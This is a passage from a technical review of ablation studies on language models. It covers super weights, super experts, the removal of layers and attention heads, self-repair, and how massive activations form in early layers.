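The critical neurons cluster in the first and last layers. Qin and colleagues propose that early layers extract basic features and late layers turn the result into an answer, while the middle layers have more redundancy, but they did not test this explanation. Late neurons could also rank high because late blocks use large values to cancel massive activations, and a score based on absolute change would pick up those values. The clustering therefore only partly supports the claim that critical components are early.

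On seven benchmarks, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero after masking. These zeros are less informative than they look because of the scoring rules. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, an answer counted only if the model wrote the exact phrase "The answer is (X)" within 50 tokens. Random guessing in the right format would have scored about 10 percent, so a zero shows that the model could no longer follow the format, not how much it still knew. The intact models also did poorly under these rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model that normally writes at length before it answers, scored 16 percent.

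Two of the other tests did not check whether answers were correct. For HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qin and colleagues counted the responses from which they could extract code. For MGSM, a set of maths problems, they counted responses that contained signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols or the word "therefore".

The sample outputs show more convincingly than the scores that these models stopped producing language. When asked five simple questions, the masked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote only long strings of slashes.

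Masking outputs elsewhere in the network did much less damage. When Qin and colleagues masked the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons in three small models, perplexity rose sixfold in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and by less than half in the two Llama models. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs of the gate- and up-projections raised the Qwen model's perplexity less, from 18.2 to 43.1, but raised the Llama models' perplexity more, from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues call the damage mild, although the rises in both Llama models exceed their tenfold threshold.

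### Experts that a model cannot spare

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total. One might expect spreading the work this way to keep the model from depending on any one component.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, recorded the largest value that each expert's down-projection produced. They classed an expert as a super expert if this value was in the top 0.5 percent, was more than a tenth of the overall maximum, and came from a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest value was 63.5. They then made the model skip the super experts whenever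 the router chose them.

| Model | Experts skipped | Layers | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 1 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8 → 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 3 and 4 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3 → 43.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking off | 3 of 6,144 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on | 3 of 6,144 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 69.4 → 4.0 |
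| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 8 to 35 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6 → 1.8 |

The last two rows show results on harder tests, such as competition mathematics, where the model reasons at length before answering. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts made almost no difference in any model.

Perplexity can badly understate a failure. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only about half, but its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 97.6 to 4 percent. On MATH-500 the model had to continue from its own output, which a perplexity test never requires, and it repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit.

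Mixtral-8x7B is the only one of these models with a single super expert. Without it, Mixtral still solved 24 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that require a written solution, compared with 57 percent before. The expert is therefore important, but not a single point of failure in the strict sense. Qwen3-30B-A3B also solved 42 percent of GSM8K without its three super experts when thinking was off, so the apparent damage depends heavily on the task.

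Part of the damage from skipping DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts may come from losing shared experts in general. Five of the ten are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. A random draw of ten from 15,677 experts would rarely include even one shared expert, and Su and colleagues do not mention a control that skipped other shared experts.

Most of the super experts in the other models are in layers 1 to 4, but three of the ten in DeepSeek-R1 are past the middle of its 61 layers. Su and colleagues skipped all ten together, so their experiment doesn't show whether the late ones matter.

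Some experts in the final layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B produce extreme values, but skipping three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. Skipping two such experts near the end of DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised it from 6.31 to 6.32. Removing the source of a large spike late in the network can therefore be harmless, which is a reason to doubt that removing the late-layer weight listed for OLMo-7B in the super-weight directory would break the model.

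### From experts to single weights

Qwen3-MoE was the only mixture-of-experts model that Wesel managed to break by zeroing candidate weights, according to a post on the blog of the AI company Ceramic. The three zeroed weights are in expert 68 of layer 1, expert 92 of layer 2 and expert 82 of layer 3, the same experts that Su and colleagues identified. They also traced the damage to one weight in each, and all three weights write to coordinate 940 of the residual stream. Wesel and Su's group both removed the three together, so this is again a small critical set.

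Wesel's examples of gibberish were generated at a sampling temperature of 2.0, far above normal. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At ordinary temperatures, the damaged model often ended its reply before writing anything, which is still a failure, but a different one from the strings of asterisks in the blog post. The intact model wrote sensible answers even at the high temperature, so temperature alone does not explain the gibberish.

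The damaged model still scored above chance on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but Wesel compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which is an easier test than having the model write an answer.

Wesel suggests that the difference between the models comes from load balancing, a training penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to the same experts. Most developers of the tested models applied the penalty within each small batch of training text. Qwen's developers applied it across the whole large batch, which lets experts specialise more and might make one of them indispensable. Wesel presents this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require expensive training runs that differ only in how they balance the load.

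The null results are also inconclusive. In the other models, removing the candidates left spikes at either the input or the output of a down-projection, but no longer at both, so the search had nothing more to flag though something was still producing the spikes. Wesel suspects a source outside the down-projection, which this method would miss.

### One neuron behind several weights

Su and colleagues applied the same weight-level search to Llama-3.2-1B, which has ordinary feed-forward blocks, and found four weights in layer 1, all in column 1417. Mao and colleagues had calculated that neuron 1417 of that layer produces almost the whole spike. The four weights carry its output to coordinates 400, 698, 1159 and 2029. When Su and colleagues set all four to zero, the model wrote repetitive and uninformative text. Llama-3.2-1B therefore depends on a few weights, and Subramanian and colleagues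 saw no effect because they removed different ones.

Qin and colleagues also found four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version of this model. If these are the same four coordinates, their four "neurons" are the coordinates that one ordinary neuron, neuron 1417, writes to. Neuron 1417 could then be a single point of failure even though none of its four weights is one individually.

The matching numbers make this plausible, but one of Qin and colleagues' control experiments suggests otherwise. Setting an output of the gate- or up-projection to zero silences the ordinary neuron it belongs to. Masking the ten highest-ranked of these outputs raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 17.9 to only 73.6, while masking the four critical neurons raised it to 1.6 million. Either neuron 1417 was not among the ten, or the four critical neurons are not simply where its output goes.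 Masking neuron 1417 alone would settle the question.

The same pattern appears in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images. Su and colleagues found two super weights in layer 1, both in column 7890, the same column as the super weight listed for Llama-2-7B. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked the down-projection outputs of LLaVA-1.5-7B by activation size alone and masked them starting with the largest. Masking four was enough to raise the model's perplexity more than 3,000-fold for all ten kinds of object they tested. Two of the four are in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. Lu and colleagues did not mask the two pairs separately, so masking the layer 30 pair may be unnecessary for this effect.

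The parts of the model that process images were much less fragile. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30 percent of the vision encoder before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then perplexity rose at most about fourfold.

InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection outputs, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model, but they also changed how they ranked the outputs, multiplying activation size by the gradient for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's language model is Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama, so it may have a much smaller critical set that they missed by using the new ranking.

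### Thousands of scattered weights

Datta and colleagues approached the problem from the gradient, with no search for spikes at all. They score a weight θ by

WAG = −θ × ∂ℓ/∂θ

where ℓ is the loss on a test example and the name stands for weight-adjusted gradient. Multiplying a weight by 1 + ε, for a small ε, changes the loss by about −ε × WAG. Removing the weight corresponds to ε = −1, so if the approximation held that far, the loss would change by the WAG score itself. Removing weights with large positive scores should then harm the model, and removing weights with large negative scores should help it.

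Removing either group ruined the model. Llama-3.2-3B scored close to zero on most of the coding, mathematics and common-sense tests after losing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million. After losing 8,000 weights, or 2 per million, Qwen3-4B began to solve a problem about a boy named Greg and then repeated "Greg" over and over. It still solved the problem when the same number of weights were removed but chosen by size or by gradient alone.

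The collapse after removing weights with negative scores shows that the formula does not predict the effect of removal, since it describes small changes and deleting a weight is a large one. The formula can still be used to find weights that matter. However, Datta and colleagues removed thousands of weights and did not look for the smallest subset that would do the same damage, so their results are not evidence for or against single points of failure.

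The locations of the selected weights complicate the claim that critical components are early. Most of the weights are in the last layers, and in Gemma3-12B up to 6,665 of them come from a single late layer with 224 million parameters. The average score per weight tends to be higher in the early and middle layers, so the late layers stand out for their extreme scores. A few early weights in the selection could still cause most of the collapse. Removing the early and late weights separately would show which ones the models depend on.

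## Experiments that remove attention heads and whole layers

Comparing early and late damage is simpler with whole layers than with scattered weights, because the layers of a standard transformer have the same design and number of weights. The residual stream makes the experiment easy to run, because if the software skips a layer, the token's vector passes unchanged to the next one.

### Skipping a layer or changing the order

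In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer in turn, and separately swapped neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than skipping one.

That range can't include the first layer, because skipping or swapping it ruined every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a single wrong one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

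To explain this pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages:

- **Detokenization:** The early layers join pieces of words and nearby tokens into larger units. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.
- **Feature engineering:** The next layers work out properties such as which sense of "bank" the text intends. A simple classifier that reads the residual stream can tell word senses apart best near the middle of the network, where the model is still very unsure of the next token.
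- **Prediction ensembling:** From about the midpoint, many neurons each raise the probability of particular tokens. Their density peaks about 85 percent of the way through.
- **Residual sharpening:** In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common, which narrows the choice.

If many components in the middle and later layers do overlapping work, removing one of those layers should have little effect. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. They write that the first layer's output depends only on the current token, but the layer contains an attention block, so it can also use information from earlier tokens.

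The argument is partly circular, because extreme sensitivity to deletion is itself one of the listed signs of the first stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives more independent support. It reports that twelve models join word pieces mainly in the first 6 to 30 percent of their layers. A few heads in layer 1 pass a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward block then combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. This shows what early layers do, but not that a model would produce gibberish without those few heads.

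### Layer removal in newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, and the largest of these eight models has 6.9 billion parameters. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed layers from two newer models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | none | 12.09 |
| | 17 | 12.42 |
| | 7 | 13.28 |
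| | 32 | 13.47 |
| | 1 | 14.88 |
| | 6 | 21.07 |
| | 1 and 2 | 63.20 |
| | 1, 2 and 3 | 25.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | none | 8.31 |
| | 11 | 9.07 |
| | 25 | 9.07 |
| | 3 | 9.99 |
| | 2 | 10.31 |
| | 24, 25 and 26 | 11.65 |
| | 2, 3 and 5 | 48.98 |

The number of later layers alone does not explain why removing an early layer does more damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layer 11 does as much damage as removing layer 25, although 20 layers follow layer 11 and only six follow layer 25. Removing layer 2 or layer 3 does more than twice as much damage as removing either of those.

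In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6 does more damage than any other single removal in the table, including that of layer 1. Layer 6 is the seventh layer, counting from 0, and is where Sun and colleagues found the step-up block that first writes massive activations. Garcia's other tests also point to layer 6. He copied the weights of one layer over those of its neighbour and measured how much the predictions changed. The result was finite for every pair except layers 0 and 1, 5 and 6, and 6 and 7.

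*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a sharp boundary at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapses when a run of layers that crosses this boundary is skipped or repeated, while skipping layers after layer 25 has little effect on accuracy. Repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly raised accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro. The boundary is about a sixth of the way through the model, where the massive activations begin.

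A perplexity of 21 indicates serious damage but not a collapse. Removing a single weight inside layer 6 could still be fatal, because removing more of a network can do less harm. Qwen3-8B's perplexity is 63 without layers 1 and 2, but only 26 if layer 3 is also removed. Perhaps layer 3 does harm when its input is faulty. Similarly, a layer that has lost one weight could do more harm than a missing layer.

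### Two reasons why an early layer might matter

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, Basu and Deb, 2026) reports the effect of skipping one layer at a time in Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. For 21 of the 31 layers tested, perplexity rose by less than 0.5. The paper describes the loss of layer 0 or layer 1 as catastrophic.

Layer 1's importance is expected, because it contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model. They list none in layer 0. That layer may matter because it completes the embedding, as Lad and colleagues suggest, or because it prepares the input that triggers the massive activation in layer 1. Skipping layer 0 and checking whether the massive activation still appears would help distinguish these explanations.

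In GPT-2 Small, the sensitivity can end abruptly. Basu and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, aggressively enough to keep only a rough approximation of each matrix. Compressing layer 0 raised perplexity from 23 to about 1.5 million, while compressing the last layer raised it to 60. Perplexity stayed below 30 when they compressed any one of layers 6 to 10. Compressing only the layer 0 matrix that feeds the neurons of the feed-forward block raised perplexity to 459,927. The damage from compressing this kind of matrix fell about 250-fold between layer 2 and layer 3. Basu and colleagues warn that their simple compression method inflates the absolute figures, but such a steep drop is hard to explain by the fact that an error in layer 2 passes through one more layer than an error in layer 3.

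Mistral-7B was far more tolerant. Pruning 90 percent of the weights in any one layer raised its perplexity by at most 33. Subramanian and colleagues made the same model collapse by removing one weight, but the two results are compatible because this kind of pruning keeps the largest weights and would almost certainly have kept that one.

The end of the network can be just as sensitive. Removing four layers from the end raised perplexity from 5.5 to 9.7 in Llama-2-7B, from about 6 to 62 in Mistral-7B, and from about 14 to 2,467 in Qwen3.5-2B. Removing four layers chosen by a better criterion raised it only to 33 in the Qwen model. These results fit Lad and colleagues' finding that both ends of a model matter more than the middle, but they come from removing several layers at once.

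*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that early components also matter more than late ones in a Falcon model that combines attention with state-space blocks, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Removing the state-space blocks in the first third of the layers lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 56.8 to 25.5 percent, about the level of guessing. Without those in the last third, it scored 53.8 percent. The middle layers mattered more for GSM8K word problems. Without the attention blocks there, the model could not solve any of these problems, although it still scored 44.1 percent on MMLU.

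*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, later layers responded most strongly to the loss of a band of internal layers rather than the outermost ones. The experiment measured changes in later computation, which do not necessarily make the text incoherent.

### A map of SmolLM2

SmolLM2-135M is a very small model with 30 layers, so testing it many times is cheap. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the weights of each layer with the average of the weights in the layers on either side:

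W(l) ← (W(l−1) + W(l+1)) / 2

He called a layer critical if this at least doubled perplexity. Nine layers in his results meet that threshold (1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 11, 24, 27 and 28), although he counted eight. In a second experiment, he added random noise to the weights of selected layers. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6.

| Layer | Perplexity with averaged weights | Perplexity with noise |
|---|---|---|
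| 0 | no valid test | 38.6 |
| 1 | 641 | 54.7 |
| 8 | 564 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 2,253 | 58.7 |
| 11 | 14,355 | 4,323 |
| 17 | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 48.6 | 26.8 |
| 27 | 53.1 | 27.7 |
| 29 | no valid test | 1,289 |

Layers 0 and 29 have only one neighbour each, so the averaging method can't test them, but Wietrzykowski records zero damage for both and classes them as redundant. The noise experiment contradicts this for layer 29. When he set all nine of his "redundant" layers to zero together, including these two, perplexity rose to 15.5 million. The map is therefore not evidence that SmolLM2 is an exception to the rule that the first layer is indispensable.

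Averaging is also a strange substitute for removal because the neurons in different layers have no common order. Averaging neuron 5 in layer 10 with neuron 5 in layer 12 mixes two unrelated neurons. The new layer may add misleading values to the residual stream, which is the spoofing problem that Li and Janson described for activations. Garcia likewise found that averaging the weights of two layers can fail badly even when the model tolerates swapping them.

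Layer 11 stands out because both methods show extreme damage there. Wietrzykowski also retrained that layer alone for 200 steps after adding the noise, and perplexity was still 176. Layer 11 is the twelfth of 30 layers, well past the start of the network. If massive activations first appear there, SmolLM2 would resemble Qwen3-8B. A search for activation spikes could quickly check whether they do. The smaller differences deserve little weight, because he measured perplexity on only ten sentences, and noise in layer 17 apparently improved the model.

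### The first attention block

Skipping a whole layer does not show whether its attention block or its feed-forward block matters. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed only the attention block from one layer of GPT-2 at a time. They tested the model on text from WikiText-2, the Penn Treebank, a collection of books and one of news articles. Removing the first attention block raised perplexity far more than removing any later one.

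Kim and colleagues also measured the gradient at each attention block's output and found it largest at the first block for all four kinds of text. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the output, which complements the test that removes the block completely. They report consistent results from other transformer variants.

GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero, so some of the damage from removing a component may come from losing its constant average output. Basu and colleagues found that they could heavily compress the matrices that determine what the heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer copy, with almost no loss in performance. This suggests that the model doesn't need the details of what those heads copy. Replacing the first attention block's output with its mean would show how much the constant matters.

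The result also concerns a complete block with 12 or more heads, so it does not imply that any one of those heads is a single point of failure.

### Why later layers repair some damage and amplify the rest

After an ablation, later components sometimes partly make up for the missing one without any retraining, which is called self-repair. Researchers detect it by measuring a token's logit, the raw score that the model's final step converts into a probability. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit. The total effect of removing it is the overall change in the logit, including any change in what later components add.

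In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with about 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer's attention block with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before.

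They also found a second kind of compensation. Late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lower it less when an attention block that raised it is removed. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit, so removing a block that added 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches parts off at random, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that self-repair does not require training with missing components. They tested only factual prompts, and the score of one answer token is weak evidence of whether the model could go on to write a coherent paragraph.

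Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual heads and ordinary text. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models and Llama-7B, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

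Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

Even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair, although little or nothing comes after them. Part of the explanation is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and the remaining contributions grow:

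Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the total change is 0.3 − 0.51, or about −0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30 percent of self-repair. They trace another part to small groups of neurons that normally cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

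Early heads often show the reverse. If a head adds only 0.05 to the logit directly but removing it lowers the logit by 0.5, the formula gives −0.45, which means the later components made the drop larger. Rushing and Nanda label this region of their results "early-layer breakage" but do not investigate it. McGrath and colleagues saw the same imbalance in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

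The difference makes sense because a late head mostly contributes directly to the next-token prediction, and other components can make similar contributions. An early head mostly produces information that later components use. If that information is missing or wrong, the computations that depend on it get worse, and another head's direct contribution to the prediction can't replace it.

The formula can miss backups for early heads. If an early head had a perfect backup, removing it would not change the logit and would barely change the head's direct effect, which is already tiny. Measured self-repair would therefore be near zero even though the model had compensated completely. The results show that later components' direct contributions to the logit do not make up for the loss of many early heads, but they can't show that early heads have no backups.

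### Losing one ability without losing language

Studies that remove attention heads often report a "collapse" on a task, which is much less severe than a loss of coherent output. For example, a model that can no longer add may still write good sentences.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its results by 40.6 percent on GSM8K and 60.2 percent on arithmetic, but by only 1.0 percent on general tasks. Using the mean instead of zero caused similar drops of 36.3, 55.4 and 1.0 percent, so the choice of replacement does not explain the result. Removing five random heads had little effect on most tasks.

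Looking up facts in a document also depends on particular heads. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks of extracting facts from company filings. It reports that removing the most important heads for one task often reduced performance on the others, and performance on some tasks collapsed. These tasks all require finding information in a long text, so they may share a mechanism that ordinary writing needs much less.

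A model can also lose its ability to choose the right language while staying coherent. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 16 heads in a vision-language model that steer which language it answers in. Zeroing these heads made the model switch to English for most questions in German and French, but not for questions in Chinese. The researchers then looked for other heads that keep the answer in Chinese, but zeroing any one of them in addition to the 16 did not move the first word of the answer far towards English.

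Heads involved in this choice also occur beyond the start of the network. *Translation Heads* (2026) ranks one head in layer 24 and one in layer 17 as the two most involved in identifying the output language. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found both language-specific heads and heads that serve many languages in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They improved the models' answers by adjusting the strength of these heads with only 20 trainable parameters. Answering in the wrong language is a serious fault, but a model with this fault still produces language.

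### The search for a single fatal head

None of these experiments found a single attention head whose loss destroys coherent output in a large model, and much of the evidence suggests that models can tolerate losing any one head. When Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn, no head's removal changed the correct token's logit by more than about 0.5 on average. A drop of 0.5 reduces the odds of the correct token by roughly 40 percent, which is a real loss but much smaller than the effect of removing a super weight.

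A model usually has to lose many attention heads before it fails at even one task. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their estimated contribution to two code-completion tasks and zeroed them in groups. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed on these tasks after losing 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and the ranking. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after losing about 200 to 400. Removing the first few heads sometimes raised accuracy. Qin and colleagues saw no sudden collapse when they masked the 1,000 highest-ranked attention outputs in three small models.

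Very small networks can depend on individual heads because they have few others to act as backups. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studied a toy transformer with four layers of four heads each. Early in training, removing any one head raised the log-loss by less than 0.02. By the end, removing any of the four heads in layer 0 raised it by 3.1 to 3.7, which multiplies perplexity by 22 to 40. The paper attributes this to those heads' role in reading the input, and cautions that zero ablation may exaggerate the damage.

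The negative evidence from large models is also incomplete. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation, which would not detect a head that matters mainly because it supplies a constant, just as mean ablation did not detect the importance of massive activations in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing each head separately and measuring perplexity and free-text generation would test for such heads. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so this would take only about a thousand short test runs.

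## How the damage travels from an early layer to the output

Zeroing a super weight changes a single number in an early layer, but the error appears in the model's choice of the next token. The most detailed explanation of how the damage travels starts with the massive activation that the weight helps create. Later attention heads use this activation to form an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning.

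Two groups did much of this work. Mingjie Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta described massive activations in 2024. In March 2026, Shangwen Sun and colleagues at New York University traced them step by step in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, using Llama 2 7B as their main example.

### Why the first token takes its own path

The weights in an attention head's average must add up to 1. The first token has nothing before it, so every head puts its full weight on the token itself. If x is the token's normalised vector, the output of the attention block is

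Attention(x) = Σ_i O_i V_i x = M x

Here V_i is the matrix that head i uses to extract information from a token, and O_i is the matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream. The combined matrix M does not depend on the prompt, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to every first token. In trained models, this map turns the token's vector towards one direction, called the trigger direction.

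Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested how general this is by putting every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens developed a massive activation there. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training. Few tokens developed a massive activation in later positions.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, also fed Llama 2 7B random vectors that correspond to no token. When placed in the first position, these vectors were longer after the second layer than the vectors of ordinary tokens in later positions. A token's position evidently affects the length of its vector much more than its meaning does.

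Wang and colleagues measured how far the first token's vector has turned toward the trigger direction when it reaches the second layer's feed-forward block. The vector's average length is 3.49, and its component along the trigger direction is about 1.5. If both figures describe the same vector, its cosine with the trigger direction is about 0.43, compared with typically about 0.016 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. When the same token comes second in the text, its component along the trigger direction is much smaller.

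Full stops and newlines also develop massive activations in some models, and the two groups explain this differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so they pass through nearly the same fixed map as a first token. Wang and colleagues removed every attention block from Llama 2 7B and ran each vocabulary token by itself through the remaining network. Of the five tokens with the longest vectors after the second layer, four, including the full stop and the newline, were tokens that spike outside the first position. The feed-forward blocks can therefore produce the spike for these tokens without attention, although attention may still contribute in the intact model.

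### A feed-forward block that squares its input

In the models that Mao and colleagues examined, the block that creates the spike responds to one input coordinate, and its output grows with the square of that coordinate. Shangwen Sun and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the trigger can be any direction.

Let h be the normalised vector that enters the block. Neuron i computes SiLU(g_i·h) × (u_i·h), where g_i and u_i are its rows in the gate- and up-projections. SiLU is the smooth threshold function. It returns almost zero for a large negative number and leaves a large positive number almost unchanged. In the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, it leaves the gate values of spiking tokens nearly unchanged, so the formula can drop it. The output at coordinate k is then

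y_k ≈ Σ_i W_ki (g_i·h)(u_i·h) = hᵀ U_k h, where U_k = Σ_i W_ki g_i u_iᵀ

The result is a single number, which equals its own transpose, so replacing U_k with U_kᵀ gives the same value. The average of the two matrices, S_k = ½(U_k + U_kᵀ), must give it too. Because S_k is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors s_j of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_j, and

hᵀ S_k h = Σ_j λ_j (s_j·h)²

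For most coordinates, many terms of this sum have comparable sizes. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so a single term is enough:

y_k ≈ λ (s·h)²

Normalisation gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and s has a length of 1. If θ is the angle between them, s·h = √d cos θ, and therefore

y_k ≈ λ d cos² θ

The paper mistakenly prints this last line as λ√d cos θ, dropping the square from the line above. When h points exactly along s in Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, the printed version gives 64λ instead of the correct 4,096λ. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which uses the squared form.

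The square makes the block very selective. A token with a cosine of 0.4 is 20 times as well aligned as a token with a cosine of 0.02, but its output is 400 times as large. Wang and colleagues measured that the average length of the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B rises from 3.49 to 932 across this block.

All the spiking coordinates in a model share nearly the same direction s, so the ratio between two of them depends only on their eigenvalues and is the same for every token. This is consistent with measurements by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who list the four largest values in one state of Llama 2 7B as 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The model has two spiking coordinates and up to two spiking tokens per text. If the first two values belong to one token and the last two to the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68. The smaller pair has a Euclidean norm of 933, almost exactly the average that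 Wang and colleagues report for first tokens.

The formula also shows why one weight can matter so much. Suppose one neuron dominates the sum, and its gate and up rows both point along s, with lengths a and b. Then λ = W_ki × a × b. Setting W_ki to zero therefore removes the neuron's entire contribution to that coordinate, however strongly the token activates the neuron. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 2 7B, where unusually large down-projection weights belong to neurons whose gate and up rows are almost parallel.

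### The step-up blocks contain the super weights

The New York group counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer. Yu and colleagues count whole layers from 0, so the second layer is their layer 1. The two sets of results and coordinates agree once the numbering is matched.

| Model | Step-up block | Layer, counting from 0 | Layer of the super weight | Coordinate the super weight writes to | Coordinates with massive activations |
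|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 of 64 | 1 | 1 | 2533 | 1415, 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 of 80 | 3 | 3 | 4743 | 2100, 4743 |

The groups used different methods, so the match is good evidence that super weights and massive activations are part of the same mechanism. It does not explain why the directory lists no weight for the second coordinate in each model.

In Llama 2 13B, the second coordinate, 2100, may have its own weight that the model can't function without. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which zeroing outlier weights in the normalisation steps of GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B caused a catastrophic loss of performance. The outlier in Llama 2 13B is at this coordinate. Yu and colleagues searched only down-projections, so they would have missed it.

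### What normalisation does to the spike

After the step-up block, the residual stream carries the spike forward. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates, so the spike stays nearly constant. Wang and colleagues collected every vector with a norm above 500 from all layers of Llama 2 7B, on 1,000 passages of WikiText-2. The average angle between pairs of these vectors was only 3.1 degrees.

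Each later block normalises this vector before using it:

norm(h) = √d × h / |h|

RMSNorm divides each vector by its root mean square. No coordinate of the result can exceed √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B, so even a spike in the thousands reaches the next block as a moderate number. The division also shrinks all the other coordinates, which hold any information about the token itself. The vectors of different tokens with spikes therefore become nearly identical.

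A toy example is a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1. The next two columns show the same vector after the large coordinate is cut by 75 percent and after it is removed.

| | Spike of 1,000 | Spike of 250 | Spike of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 1,002 | 258 | 64 |
| Spike after normalisation | 63.9 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Each other coordinate after normalisation | 0.064 | 0.248 | 1.000 |
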